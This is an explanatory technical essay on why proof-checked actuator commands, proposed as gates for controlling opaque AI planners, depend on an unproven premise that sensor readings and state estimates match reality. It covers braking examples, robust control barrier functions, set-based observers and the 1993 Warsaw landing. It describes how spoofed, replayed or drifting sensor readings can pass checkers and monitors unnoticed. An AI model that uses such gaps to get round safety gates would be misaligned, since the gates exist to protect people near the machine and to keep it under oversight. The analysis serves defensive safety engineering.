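# Sensor integrity and state estimates as unverified premises of certified actuator commands

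## What a certified actuator command takes for granted

An actuator is the part of a machine that acts on the world, such as a brake, a valve or a motor. A proof-gated actuator moves only after a checker, which is a small trusted program or device, has accepted a certificate. The certificate is a machine-checkable proof that a given command keeps the system within a stated safety condition. The planner that proposes the command can be arbitrarily large and opaque, because a command without a valid certificate has no effect. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have proposed this arrangement for controlling AI systems that nobody can fully inspect.

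The proof concerns physical facts, such as the obstacle's distance and the car's speed, but the checker has only numbers from sensors. Every certificate therefore depends on a state premise, the assumption that these numbers match the world, exactly or within a stated margin. If the premise is false, a valid proof can still allow a dangerous command.

### The proposals, and a car that works this way

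The most ambitious version is in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Their "provable contracts" are rules that secure hardware enforces by checking a formal specification before a device acts. Drones and DNA synthesizers would not run without a proof of safety. An AI may write the code and the proof, but never the proof-checker. The scheme extends proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1998 idea that a program should arrive with a proof about its own behaviour. It relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language written in 300 lines of Python. They also list "provably valid sensors" among the problems still to solve.

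A year later, both men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which describes a broader framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. Formally, the world model takes a state and an action and returns possible probabilities for the next state and observation, while the AI chooses its actions based only on past observations and actions. States and observations are therefore separate, and the world model has to describe how sensors connect them.

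According to a footnote in the same work, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proved policy should stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 100 seconds. False sensor readings are one way a model can be wrong.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British public research programme, Ammann judged in May 2026 that timely international agreement on such a "gatekeeper" workflow had become less likely. The programme now puts more of its money into tools for AI-assisted proof. Ammann also noted that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The state premise is one of those assumptions.

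A small version of the gate already exists. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, tested one on a one-tenth-scale race car with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car's main controller does the hard work of interpreting the scene. It then submits a certificate with three parts: the proposed action, a selection of lidar points that carry the sensor's digital signature, and, where necessary, the inference that those points should support. The checker tests whether every point lies beyond the stopping distance, whether the points span the lane, and whether the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle above a set size. If the certificate passes, the car drives on. If it fails, the checker blocks the command or substitutes a safer one. (The certificate here is evidence for a safety argument that the researchers proved in advance,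 rather than a fresh proof for each command.)

The checker had 32 lines of code, and the controller had 2,162. When the researchers dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, the checker accepted certificates that omitted the confetti. They then altered the controller so that it also omitted plastic cables representing fallen branches. The missing points left a gap, so the certificate failed the density test and the car did not proceed.

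Jackson and colleagues removed the perception software from the trusted base, the set of parts that must work for the guarantee to hold, but the sensors and actuators stayed in it. The car's speed measurements were too inaccurate to use, so the checker always used the car's maximum speed instead.

Other designs put the gate in the same place. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, which derives a monitor from a proved model and places it between the controller and the actuator. If the monitor vetoes a command, a safe fallback replaces it. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) puts a simpler checking module in a protected area of the processor. This module uses designer-written rules instead of proofs. It observes the system's state, then looks up which commands are valid in that state. Both designs use sensor data to decide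 whether to allow a command.

Refusing a command is not always safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should simply switch off a moving car's controller, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. For a car, the natural backup is to brake.

### The braking example

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v toward an obstacle at distance d, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate b. It needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) on the way. It may proceed only if

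d ≥ v²/(2b).

This is the condition under which full braking, starting now, can still stop the vehicle in time. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) uses a strict version, 2Bd > v², as the starting condition of a safety proof. A real controller also needs room for the distance the vehicle covers before the next decision, which the simple form leaves out. At a steady 20 m/s, with a tenth of a second between decisions, that distance is 2 m.

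Suppose the checker receives d = 50 m, v = 20 m/s and b = 5 m/s². The stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 m, which is less than 50 m, so the command passes. The checker can verify the arithmetic and the proof that any vehicle obeying these equations of motion can stop in time from any state that satisfies the inequality. But it has to accept the three input values as given. The table shows what happens if one of them is wrong and the vehicle brakes fully from the moment of the check.

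| What is true on the road | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is 25 m/s, not 20 | 62.5 m | 11.2 m/s |
| Obstacle is 35 m away, not 50 | 40 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Brakes achieve 3 m/s², not 5 | 66.7 m | 10 m/s |

The distance d and speed v describe the vehicle's present state and reach the checker through sensors. The braking rate b is normally part of the world model. An engineer chooses it in advance, and wet leaves can make it wrong. Platzer illustrates how little a proof helps with this by pointing out that renaming a bouncing-ball model as a car and proving it safe does not make any actual car safer.

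The assumption about d and v is easy to miss in a formal model, because many models use a single symbol for both the physical speed and the speed in the controller's memory. Xiang and colleagues used separate symbols, v_p for the physical speed and v_s for the sensed speed, so they had to add a line setting v_s equal to v_p. That line is the state premise for speed. When they replaced it with a line that lets v_s take any value, as it could if an attacker controlled the sensor, the model was no longer safe.

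*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) instead puts the braking inequality among its assumptions about the environment. Its model admits only obstacles that the vehicle still has room to brake for. This is reasonable because, as *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) notes, no controller can guarantee safety from a state that already violates the safety constraint. But the proof therefore does not cover the case where the obstacle is actually closer than the braking distance.

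Current robot systems have the same structure. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the safety decision to a neural network small enough to analyse, with two layers of 32 units. The property to verify is about sensor readings, such as lidar distances and the robot's position, and has the form "if the sensor vector lies in this region, the network does not choose an unsafe action". *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes how relying on readings can go wrong with a learned safety model. A robot arm on a mobile base proposes a movement, and the safety model receives a corrupted image, predicts three seconds without an obstacle, and approves the movement.

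### From the road to the checker

The true state is the physical quantities as they are, here the actual distance and the actual speed. A measurement is the number that a sensor reports about one of them. Measurements are noisy and rarely cover everything a certificate needs, so most machines run an observer, an algorithm that computes a state estimate from past commands and measurements. A common kind of observer predicts the next measurement from a model of the machine and then corrects itself:

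new estimate = prediction + L × (measurement − predicted measurement).

The weight L sets how far each measurement moves the estimate. If the observer predicts a speed of 20.0 m/s, the sensor reads 20.4 m/s and L is 0.25, the new estimate is 20.1 m/s. The checker uses this estimate in place of the true speed.

A car's speed reading typically begins at a toothed ring that turns with the wheel. A magnetic pickup beside the ring produces a voltage that rises and falls as the teeth pass. The pickup is the transducer, the component that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. It responds to the wheel's rotation rather than the car's motion, so a worn tyre shifts the reading slightly, and a wheel that locks on ice produces a reading of zero while the car is still sliding.

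Transducers also respond to signals they were not designed to measure. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor hardware weaknesses, describes two broad ways this happens. A signal of the right kind can exceed the sensor's design range, or a signal of the wrong kind, such as sound reaching a motion sensor, can still produce an output. *Sensor Security* (2022) explains that physical signals in the environment carry no encryption, so a transducer converts a fake one into a usable electrical signal just as it does a real one.

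Next, circuits amplify and filter the voltage, and a digitizer samples it. A signal that varies faster than half the sampling rate appears as a slower one. At 1,000 samples a second, a 900 Hz signal looks like a 100 Hz signal, and a speed computed from it would be one ninth of the true value. Designers filter out such frequencies, though Xiao and colleagues note that strong signals still leak through. The wiring can also act as an antenna, and *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) describes how the digitizer then converts the stray signal together with the sensor's true output, so a single number reflects both.

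The number then crosses a network inside the vehicle, which can delay it, lose it, corrupt it, or deliver a message from some other device under the sensor's name. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second is enough to make a distance reading 2 m too long.

The observer comes last and adds errors of its own if its model omits a slope in the road or if it gives too much weight to a bad sensor. Its output looks equally precise whichever of these things has gone wrong.

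A monitor can compare the machine's observed behaviour with the model and raise an alarm when they disagree. This helps particularly when the value of b is wrong, since the monitor can detect that the car is slowing less than predicted. But, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) acknowledges, only measurements can show whether the model matches reality, and the monitor depends on the same sensors and state estimates as the checker.

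### Error, faults and adversaries

There are three different reasons a certificate can give the speed as 20 m/s when the true speed is something else. The first is ordinary error, which comes from noise, rounding, delay and approximations in the model, and is present even when every part works as designed. Engineers can measure how large it usually gets and allow a margin for it.

A fault is a part that no longer works as designed, such as a broken tooth on the ring or a loose wire. The resulting error can be of any size, but it is unrelated to what the certificate requires. A dead speed sensor might read zero, which makes the braking check pass, or absurdly high, which makes it fail. Engineers usually handle faults with failure rates and spare parts.

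An adversary who wants a collision can choose the sensor error. They will aim for a reported speed low enough to satisfy the inequality and plausible enough to raise no alarm, at the moment when it does the most damage. One method is spoofing, or feeding a sensor a false physical signal that it reports as a real measurement. Failure rates are of little use here. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundancy: if two components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and fail independently, both fail with probability at most 1/n². The calculation does not hold when one person attacks both sensors at once, because the failures are no longer independent.

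The checker cannot distinguish these cases using a single number, and the car hits the obstacle at the same speed in all of them. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because a margin that covers the usual noise may not cover the error from a broken part, and an adversary has no reason to stay within it.

### What a signature on a reading establishes

Cryptography deals with part of the problem. A sensor that holds a secret key can attach a digital signature to each reading, and any device with the matching public key can check it. As long as the key stays secret, a valid signature shows that the reading comes from the named device and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that the reading is accurate. If a false signal makes the speed sensor register 20 m/s in a car travelling at 25 m/s, the sensor will still give the wrong reading a valid signature. *Taxonomy and Challenges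 of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) makes the same point that a sensor can remain open to outside interference even where cryptographic protocols protect the data.

Someone can record a signed message and replay it to the checker ten minutes later. The signature will still be valid, and the message may have been accurate when it was recorded. A counter or time stamp covered by the signature lets the checker detect the old message, but it doesn't help if someone plays an old physical signal back to the sensor, because the sensor will sign the resulting reading as new.

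Jackson and colleagues claim that the sensor data in their certificates cannot be faked. This holds against the car's own controller, which can leave out lidar points but cannot invent them. The claim does not cover a person who shines a laser into the lidar. Xiang and colleagues report that other researchers have used this method to manipulate a vehicle's distance measurements. Jackson and colleagues are consistent about this, since they place the sensors in the trusted base, but doing so only assumes that the sensors are reliable and does not protect them from attack.

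The word "integrity" has two meanings here. In cryptography it usually means that nobody has altered a message. Xiao and colleagues define a sensor's integrity as its measurement correctly reflecting the physical quantity. A speed reading can have either kind without the other. The signed reading of 20 m/s from the car travelling at 25 m/s is unaltered but false, while an unsigned reading from a cheap sensor may be exactly right.

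## Proofs about the estimated state and proofs about the true state

Let x be the true state, x̂ the state estimate, and y the measurements the estimate is based on. Let Safe(s, u) mean that command u, issued in state s, keeps the system within its safety condition. Let X(y) be the set of states compatible with the measurements, for example every distance within 2 m of the reading.

### Three claims about one command

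| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The command is safe at the estimate | Safe(x̂, u) |
| The command is safe at the true state | Safe(x, u) |
| The command is safe at every compatible state | Safe(s, u) for every s in X(y) |

People near the machine need the command to be safe at the true state, x. But the checker never receives x, so it can only prove one of the other two claims, and it needs a premise to conclude from that claim that the command is safe at x.

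A command that is safe at the estimated state may be unsafe at the true state, as the earlier braking examples showed. The checker can also refuse a command that would have been safe, for example when the speed sensor reads far too high.

A robust certificate proves one command safe at every compatible state. This covers the estimate, as long as x̂ is itself in X(y). It covers the true state only if

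x ∈ X(y).

A robust certificate proves that the command is safe for every state in a set, so it proves the command safe for the true state x only if x is in that set. The certificate therefore still depends on a premise about the state, although "x is somewhere in this set" is much more likely to be true than "x equals the estimate x̂".

The checker cannot derive this premise from its own inputs. Suppose an obstacle is 28 m away and the sensor reads 28 m, or the obstacle is 20 m away and the sensor still reads 28 m because of a fault or an attack. Any checker that receives only this reading must return the same answer in both cases, though the premise is true only in the first. A second sensor would rule out some possibilities, but the same argument then applies to the pair of readings.

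Control theorists generally state this assumption openly. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) write the estimate as x̂ = x + e, where x is the true state and e is an unknown error. They assume that e lies in a known set, which may depend on the measurement y. Subtracting each possible error from the estimate gives X(y), the set of possible true states. The error set must come from knowledge of the sensor or, for cameras, from data.

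### The braking check with a margin

Suppose a car can brake at b = 8 m/s², its estimated distance to an obstacle is 28 m, and its estimated speed is 20 m/s. At that speed it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, so the plain check passes with a 3 m margin.

Now suppose the distance estimate may be off by 2 m either way and the speed estimate by 1 m/s. The possible true states form a rectangle, from 26 to 30 m and from 19 to 21 m/s. Stopping gets harder as the distance falls and the speed rises, so the checker only has to test the corner at 26 m and 21 m/s. There the car needs 21²/16 = 27.6 m to stop but has only 26 m, so the robust check fails. If that corner is the true state, the car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s even under full braking.

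At 20 m/s, the two errors together account for 4.6 m of road. The distance error adds 2 m at any speed, while the speed error adds 2.6 m at 20 m/s and 5.1 m at 40 m/s. The checker can also refuse a safe command. If the estimate is exactly right, the car could have stopped, but the checker intervenes anyway.

In the worst case, a car can no longer stop by the time the robust check fails, so the checker must test whether the check would still pass at the *next* decision. With a tenth of a second between decisions, a car at 21 m/s covers another 2.1 m, which raises the smallest acceptable estimate to 31.7 m. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that software can raise an exception when something goes wrong, but a physical system cannot go back and try something else. A rule such as "stay at least one foot from other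 cars" therefore has to become a test of stopping distance, applied well before the gap is down to a foot.

### One command for every possible state

In the braking example, full braking is the best command everywhere in the rectangle, but steering is harder. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle with at least 1 m between their centres, and it has room to shift sideways by at most 1 m. The obstacle's centre is somewhere between 0.3 m left and 0.3 m right of the robot's path. Shifting 0.7 m left is enough if the obstacle is 0.3 m to the right, and shifting 0.7 m right is enough if it is 0.3 m to the left. Each possible position has a safe command, but no single command is safe for both of these positions, because that would take a shift of 1.3 m to either side and the robot has room for only 1 m.

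A certificate must prove that a single command is safe for every possible state, because the machine has to issue one command while its true state is uncertain. It is not enough to prove that each possible state has some safe command, since that holds here even though no single command is safe for all of them.

In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2022) restrict the controller to commands that are safe for every state in the observer's set of possible states. They prove that a suitably smooth controller restricted in this way keeps the true state safe, provided the observer's set always contains the true state. They also note that finding such a controller can be difficult, and there may be no command that is safe for every possible state.

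If it is, the checker has no robust certificate to accept, and the robot needs another option. It may be able to stop short of the obstacle, which is safe wherever the obstacle is, provided the robot starts braking early enough. Another measurement might shrink the set until one side is clearly safe. Dean and colleagues mention a common software remedy, a "slack variable" that lets the controller violate the safety inequality in exchange for a large mathematical penalty. This keeps the controller running, but the guarantee does not hold whenever the slack is above zero.

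Rober, Jia and How (2026) observed the steering problem in simulation in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. A robot had to reach a goal directly behind a round obstacle, from 1,000 starting points at each of six error levels. With two existing methods that look for one command safe across the whole set, robots dithered in front of the obstacle and either reached the goal slowly or failed to reach it within the 20-second limit.

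### Control barrier functions

Most recent work on this problem uses control barrier functions, which turn a safety condition into an inequality that a computer can test many times a second. Suppose the state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the state's rate of change, f(x) describes how the system moves on its own, and g(x) describes how the command affects it. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. Its value works as a safety margin. The margin changes at the rate L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u, where L_f h is the part due to the system's own motion and L_g h is the effect of each unit of command. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some command satisfies

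L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Some definitions use a strict inequality. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts safe and always satisfies the inequality stays safe. A "safety filter" takes the main controller's proposed command and finds the nearest command that satisfies the inequality.

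For example, suppose a cart approaches a wall at a commanded speed u and must stay at least 5 m away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, the margin is h = d − 5, which shrinks at rate u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the rule becomes u ≤ 0.5(d − 5). The cart may travel at up to 10 m/s when it is 25 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 7 m away, and it must stop at 5 m.

All of this assumes that the filter knows x. Dean and colleagues replace the inequality with a *measurement-robust* version that uses only the estimate:

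L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(y)(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The new term is a safety deduction:

- ε(y) is the error bound, the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state given the measurement.
- K₁ limits how much L_f h can change per unit of distance between two states.
- K₂ does the same for α(h).
- K₃ does the same for L_g h. It multiplies the size of the command, ‖u‖, because uncertainty about what a command does matters more when the command is large.

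By these definitions, moving from x̂ to x changes the quantities in the original inequality by no more than the deduction, so if the robust inequality holds at x̂, the original one holds at x. The deduction is zero when there is no estimation error.

For the cart, only α(h) varies with distance, so K₂ is 0.5 and K₁ and K₃ are zero. An error bound of 2 m gives a deduction of 1 m/s. At an estimated distance of 25 m, the speed limit drops from 10 to 9 m/s, which equals the limit without the deduction for a cart at 23 m.

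In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) simulated a Segway whose position estimate was always 0.4 m too low. The true position left the safe set after three seconds under a plain filter but stayed inside under the robust filter. They also ran the method on a physical Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

The deduction can become so large that no command satisfies the inequality. Each extra unit of command improves the margin by at most the size of L_g h(x̂), but it also increases the deduction by ε(y)K₃. When ε(y)K₃ exceeds the size of L_g h(x̂), a larger command makes the inequality harder to meet, and the machine is safe only if it would stay safe without any command. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that some systems have a control barrier function but no measurement-robust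 one.

### An error bound that shrinks

Agrawal and Panagou raise a different objection. A single measurement often isn't enough to place the true state within a known ball, though the measurement-robust method assumes it is. A range sensor, for instance, measures distance, but it takes several readings to work out the speed. An observer combines readings over time, and its error may shrink as they accumulate.

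Wang and Xu (2021), in *Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems*, assume an observer with a known error bound M(t) at each time t. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L·M(t).

A controller that keeps the right-hand side at or above zero therefore keeps the true state safe. M(t) may be constant, decay exponentially, or equal half the width of an interval that the observer computes as it runs. If the cart's bound is M(t) = 0.5 + 3.5e^(−t) metres, its estimated distance must be at least 9 m at the start, but only about 6 m two seconds later. The constant 0.5 m term represents continuing noise.

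Agrawal and Panagou's version for an observer of this kind requires the command to satisfy

rate of change of h(x̂) ≥ −α(h(x̂) − L·M(t)) + L·M′(t),

where M′(t) is the rate of change of the bound. A shrinking bound makes M′(t) negative, which relaxes the requirement. If the bound shrinks fast enough compared with the rate at which α lets the system approach danger, M(t) drops out of a sufficient condition altogether, although the estimate still needs the full margin at the start. They also warn that an observer and a controller designed separately can be unsafe together, even without disturbances.

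The state premise now requires that the initial error was within its limit and that every disturbance and measurement error since then was within its own. A spoofed reading can violate the measurement error limit, and M(t), as computed from its formula, will then keep shrinking while the real error grows.

### Unknown bounds and limited actuators

What if nobody knows the error bound? Nanayakkara and colleagues use the inequality

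L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁y + γ₂y², where y here means the size of L_g h(x̂),

and the designer chooses the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. No error bound appears. They prove that the original safe set stays safe while the error is below one threshold. Between that threshold and a higher one, the system stays in an enlarged set where h may go slightly below zero. If h = 0 means 5 m from a wall, losing a little of that is tolerable. If h = 0 means contact, the enlarged set includes collisions. And engineers still need an error bound to find out which of these guarantees they have.

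Larger constants give more protection, up to a point. In one simulation, a robot was supposed to weave along a corridor, with an estimate that always made it look safer than it was. With both constants at 2 and a small error, it stayed near the middle instead of weaving. Very large constants also make the controller overreact to small changes in the estimate, which lowers the thresholds again. Rober and colleagues tested this filter on a simulated quadrotor at a higher error level. The quadrotor collided in 15.5% of runs with both constants at 0.2 and in 3.8% with both at 1.

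Real motors and brakes have limits, so the inequality may require a command that the machine can't carry out. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a backup controller that is already known to keep the system safe within a small region. At each decision, the computer predicts where the backup controller would take the estimated state over the next few seconds, and puts a tube around the predicted path wide enough to contain the true path. If the whole tube is safe and ends in the backup region, the backup command is safe and within the actuator's limits.

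In the braking example, the backup controller applies full braking, which takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. A position error of 2 m and a speed error of 1 m/s widen the tube to 4.5 m on each side by the end, close to the 4.6 m margin found earlier. For general nonlinear systems, the available formula makes the tube widen exponentially, which van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge can be impractical. Their theorem also assumes bounded measurement noise and an exact model of the machine's motion. In a simulation with noisy position readings, the true state stayed safe throughout, but the simulation omitted some terms that the theorem requires, so it illustrates the method but does not strictly test the theorem.

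Rober and colleagues proposed a compromise for the obstacle that might be on either side. Their filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the inequality that does not depend on the command, but it evaluates the command's effect only at the estimated state. The robot can then commit to a side, but the command might work less well at the true state, so safety isn't yet guaranteed. They therefore test the command after choosing it. If the inequality holds by a margin that covers the largest possible shortfall in the command's effect, the command is safe for every possible state. A checker could use a test like this regardless of how a planner found the command.

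They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the formal guarantee. At the same error level as before, the simulated quadrotor collided in 17.7% of runs with a standard filter and in none of 1,000 runs with either of the new filters.

The researchers then tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They shifted its position estimate sideways by another 15 cm and recorded its true position with motion capture. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the learned filter, compared with seven of ten with a standard filter. Ten runs are too few to measure the difference precisely. The researchers had set the error bound to cover both the drift and the added shift, so the state premise was true by design.

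### What a verified monitor can conclude

If the premise can't be proved, a monitor may still be able to detect when it is false. Mitsch and Platzer build on the ModelPlex monitors described earlier and prove what follows when such a monitor is satisfied. The basic monitor checks whether the model could have gone from one measured state to the next. For example, if x always grows at rate x² + x, it can go from 2 to 3 but can't decrease from 2.

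A fallback controller can provably recover from a bad control decision, because the monitor catches the decision before it reaches the actuator. A mismatch between the model and the physical world is harder to recover from, because it shows up only in later measurements. The recovery theorem for that case assumes that the fallback acts from the *start* of the violation.

When sensors are imprecise, the model also has to limit the difference between true and measured values. The central difficulty, according to Mitsch and Platzer, is that the machine cannot measure the quantities that determine whether the model is accurate, so the monitor has to draw indirect conclusions from how other quantities change.

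In the braking example, a car travelling at up to 21 m/s gets at most 2.1 m closer to a fixed obstacle in a tenth of a second. Each distance reading may be off by up to 2 m, so successive readings can fall by at most 6.1 m. A drop from 28 m to 20 m between readings therefore raises an alarm. But if the sensor always reads 8 m too long, the readings go from 28 to 26 to 24 m as the true distance goes from 20 to 18 to 16 m. Each change is within the limit, so the monitor raises no alarm before the crash. The absence of an alarm shows that some motion within the error limits would explain the readings, but the car's actual motion may be different.

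### Many checks, small probabilities

Since engineers can't rule out a false premise, they may try to make it very unlikely. Suppose that the premise is false with probability one in a million at each check, and that the machine makes ten checks a second. An hour contains 36,000 checks. If they are independent, the chance that the premise is false at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^36,000 ≈ 3.5%.

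This is the (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation from Dalrymple and colleagues again, where ε is the chance of an error at each of n steps. Their formula needs either independent errors or a limit on the chance of each new error given that none has happened yet. Without either, the guaranteed chance of no errors is only 1 − nε. For this hour the two formulas give nearly the same result, 96.5% and 96.4%. In the earlier case of ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee drops from 37% to zero.

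Real sensor errors tend to come in runs. Mud on a lens for one minute can spoil 600 checks in a row. If every false premise belonged to such a run, the same average rate would affect only about 0.006% of hours. But each run would last far longer than the 2.5 seconds the car needs to stop, whereas the next reading, a tenth of a second later, might correct an isolated error. So 3.5% is not the probability of a collision, and the per-check rate alone does not determine that probability.

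If the checks are independent, getting the hourly probability below one in a million would require a per-check probability of about one in 36 billion. One machine would need 114 years to make that many checks, so direct testing can't establish the rate. If an attacker chooses when to interfere, there may be no stable rate to measure.

### The 1993 landing at Warsaw

A gate can also fail by refusing a safe command. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had heard a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in fast and slightly banked. The right wheels touched down first, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later, more than halfway along the runway.

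The A320 slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and add drag. Spoilers and reverse thrust can be disastrous in the air, so its computers allowed them only when they inferred that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers required either a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main landing-gear leg or wheels turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). Reverse thrust required that load on both legs. The pilots could not override these rules.

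The aircraft was resting on one side, so the left leg carried no load. The wheels that had touched down were sliding on a film of water and not turning fast enough. The spoilers and reverse thrust came on only when the left wheels touched down, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also listed the design of the braking logic as a factor.

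This happened even though the sensors correctly measured a low load on the left leg and slowly turning wheels. The error was in inferring from those readings that the aircraft was in the air. The computers blocked the spoilers because deploying them would have been unsafe in the inferred state, although it would have been safe in the true one.

A robust certificate based on the same two readings would not have solved the problem. The readings fit both an aircraft just above the runway, where deploying the spoilers was dangerous, and one sliding along it, where not deploying them was dangerous. A lower load threshold would have released the spoilers in more landings like this one, but also more easily after a brief touch or a bounce. Another measurement, such as height above the runway, could have helped distinguish the two cases.

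## Observers that compute guaranteed bounds on the state

The sensor readings at Warsaw were consistent with two very different states, and the braking logic used only one of them. A set-membership observer computes the set of all states consistent with the readings. Like the shrinking error bounds described earlier, it assumes that every error so far has stayed within its limit. A robust certificate can then cover the whole set.

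### Predict, intersect, repeat

Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, describe the machine with two equations:

next state = f(state, command) + w

measurement = C × state + v

Here f is the model of how the machine moves, and C picks out the quantities the sensors measure. The disturbance w and the measurement noise v are unknown, but each lies in a known set.

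The observer starts from a set that contains the true state. It applies f to every state in the set and adds every possible disturbance, which gives the states the machine could be in one step later. When the next measurement arrives, the observer discards any predicted state that could not have produced it with the allowed noise. The remaining states are the starting set for the next step. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so practical observers compute a larger set that contains it, and therefore still contains the true state.

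Suppose an automated car tracks a lorry ahead of it, ten times a second. The lorry is somewhere between 0 and 2 m along the road, written [0, 2], and moves 0.9 to 1.1 m per step, so the predicted set is [0.9, 3.1]. The sensor reads 2.5 m with an error of at most 0.5 m, which allows [2.0, 3.0]. This interval lies entirely inside the prediction, so it becomes the new set, and the next prediction is [2.9, 4.1].

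If the sensor now reads 5.0 m, the measurement allows [4.5, 5.5], which does not overlap the prediction. Because the intersection is empty, at least one assumption must be false, but the test does not identify which. The error may be in the new reading, the previous reading, the limits on the lorry's movement or the original interval. The test never gives a false alarm while all the assumptions hold, but it can miss faults, particularly when the observer's sets are much larger than necessary.

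Suppose the lorry is really at 3.05 m, and a fault or an attacker makes the sensor read 4.4 m. The measurement allows [3.9, 4.9], which overlaps the prediction in [3.9, 4.1]. This raises no alarm and leaves a set only 0.2 m wide. A good reading of 3.1 m would have left [2.9, 3.6], more than three times as wide. The false reading produces a tighter set that doesn't contain the lorry, and the car's checker will overestimate the available road by at least 0.85 m.

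If the sensor then recovers, the alarm comes one step late. The prediction is [4.8, 5.2], so a correct reading of about 4.05 m leaves the set empty. An observer that rejected the latest reading would reject the correct one. An attacker who keeps control of the sensor can avoid even this alarm by moving the false position forward at 1.1 m per step. If the lorry moves at 0.9 m per step, the error grows by 2 m every second.

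### The difference from a Kalman filter

Most machines use a Kalman filter, which also alternates between predicting and correcting but treats disturbances and noise as random with known statistics. Along with each estimate, it computes a covariance, which describes how large the error is likely to be. If the errors follow a bell curve, a band of three standard deviations around the estimate misses the true value about once in 370 estimates. At ten estimates a second, that is one miss every 37 seconds on average, though misses would come in runs, as other sensor errors do. No number of standard deviations gives a limit that the error cannot exceed.

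The covariance of a standard linear Kalman filter also depends only on the assumed statistics, not on the readings. If a sensor sticks at one value, the covariance stays as small as before, so engineers need a separate test to detect the fault.

Despite this, the two approaches share much of their mathematics. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) limited the total "energy" of the uncertainty, meaning that the weighted squares of the initial error, the disturbances and the noise could add up to at most 1 over the whole period. They proved that the set of possible states is then exactly an ellipsoid:

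(x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ 1 − δ².

The centre c and shape matrix Σ follow the equations of a Kalman filter. The term δ² is the sum of the weighted squared differences between the measurements and their predicted values. Larger differences make the ellipsoid smaller, because explaining them uses up part of the energy. When δ² reaches 0.75, every axis is half as long as it would be with perfect agreement. If δ² exceeds 1, the ellipsoid is empty. So here too, a false reading can make the bound look better than it is.

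In practice, engineers more often know a limit on each disturbance and measurement error at every moment. The set of possible states is then no longer an ellipsoid, so Bertsekas and Rhodes enclose it in one.

Guaranteed bounds on the state need not be much looser than statistical ones. *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021) reports sets that are about as large as a Kalman filter's three-standard-deviation band and are guaranteed to contain the true state if the noise stays within its bounds.

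### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

In the lorry example every set is an interval. With two or more unknown quantities, the shape of the set starts to matter.

Suppose a position p and a speed v each lie between −1 and 1, and one step adds the speed to the position. The possible states then form a parallelogram, because a high new position requires a high speed. If a sensor shows that the new position is between 1.5 and 2, the speed must be at least 0.5. An observer that stores only intervals would replace the parallelogram with the smallest box around it. The box allows every speed at every position, so the same reading would not narrow the range of possible speeds.

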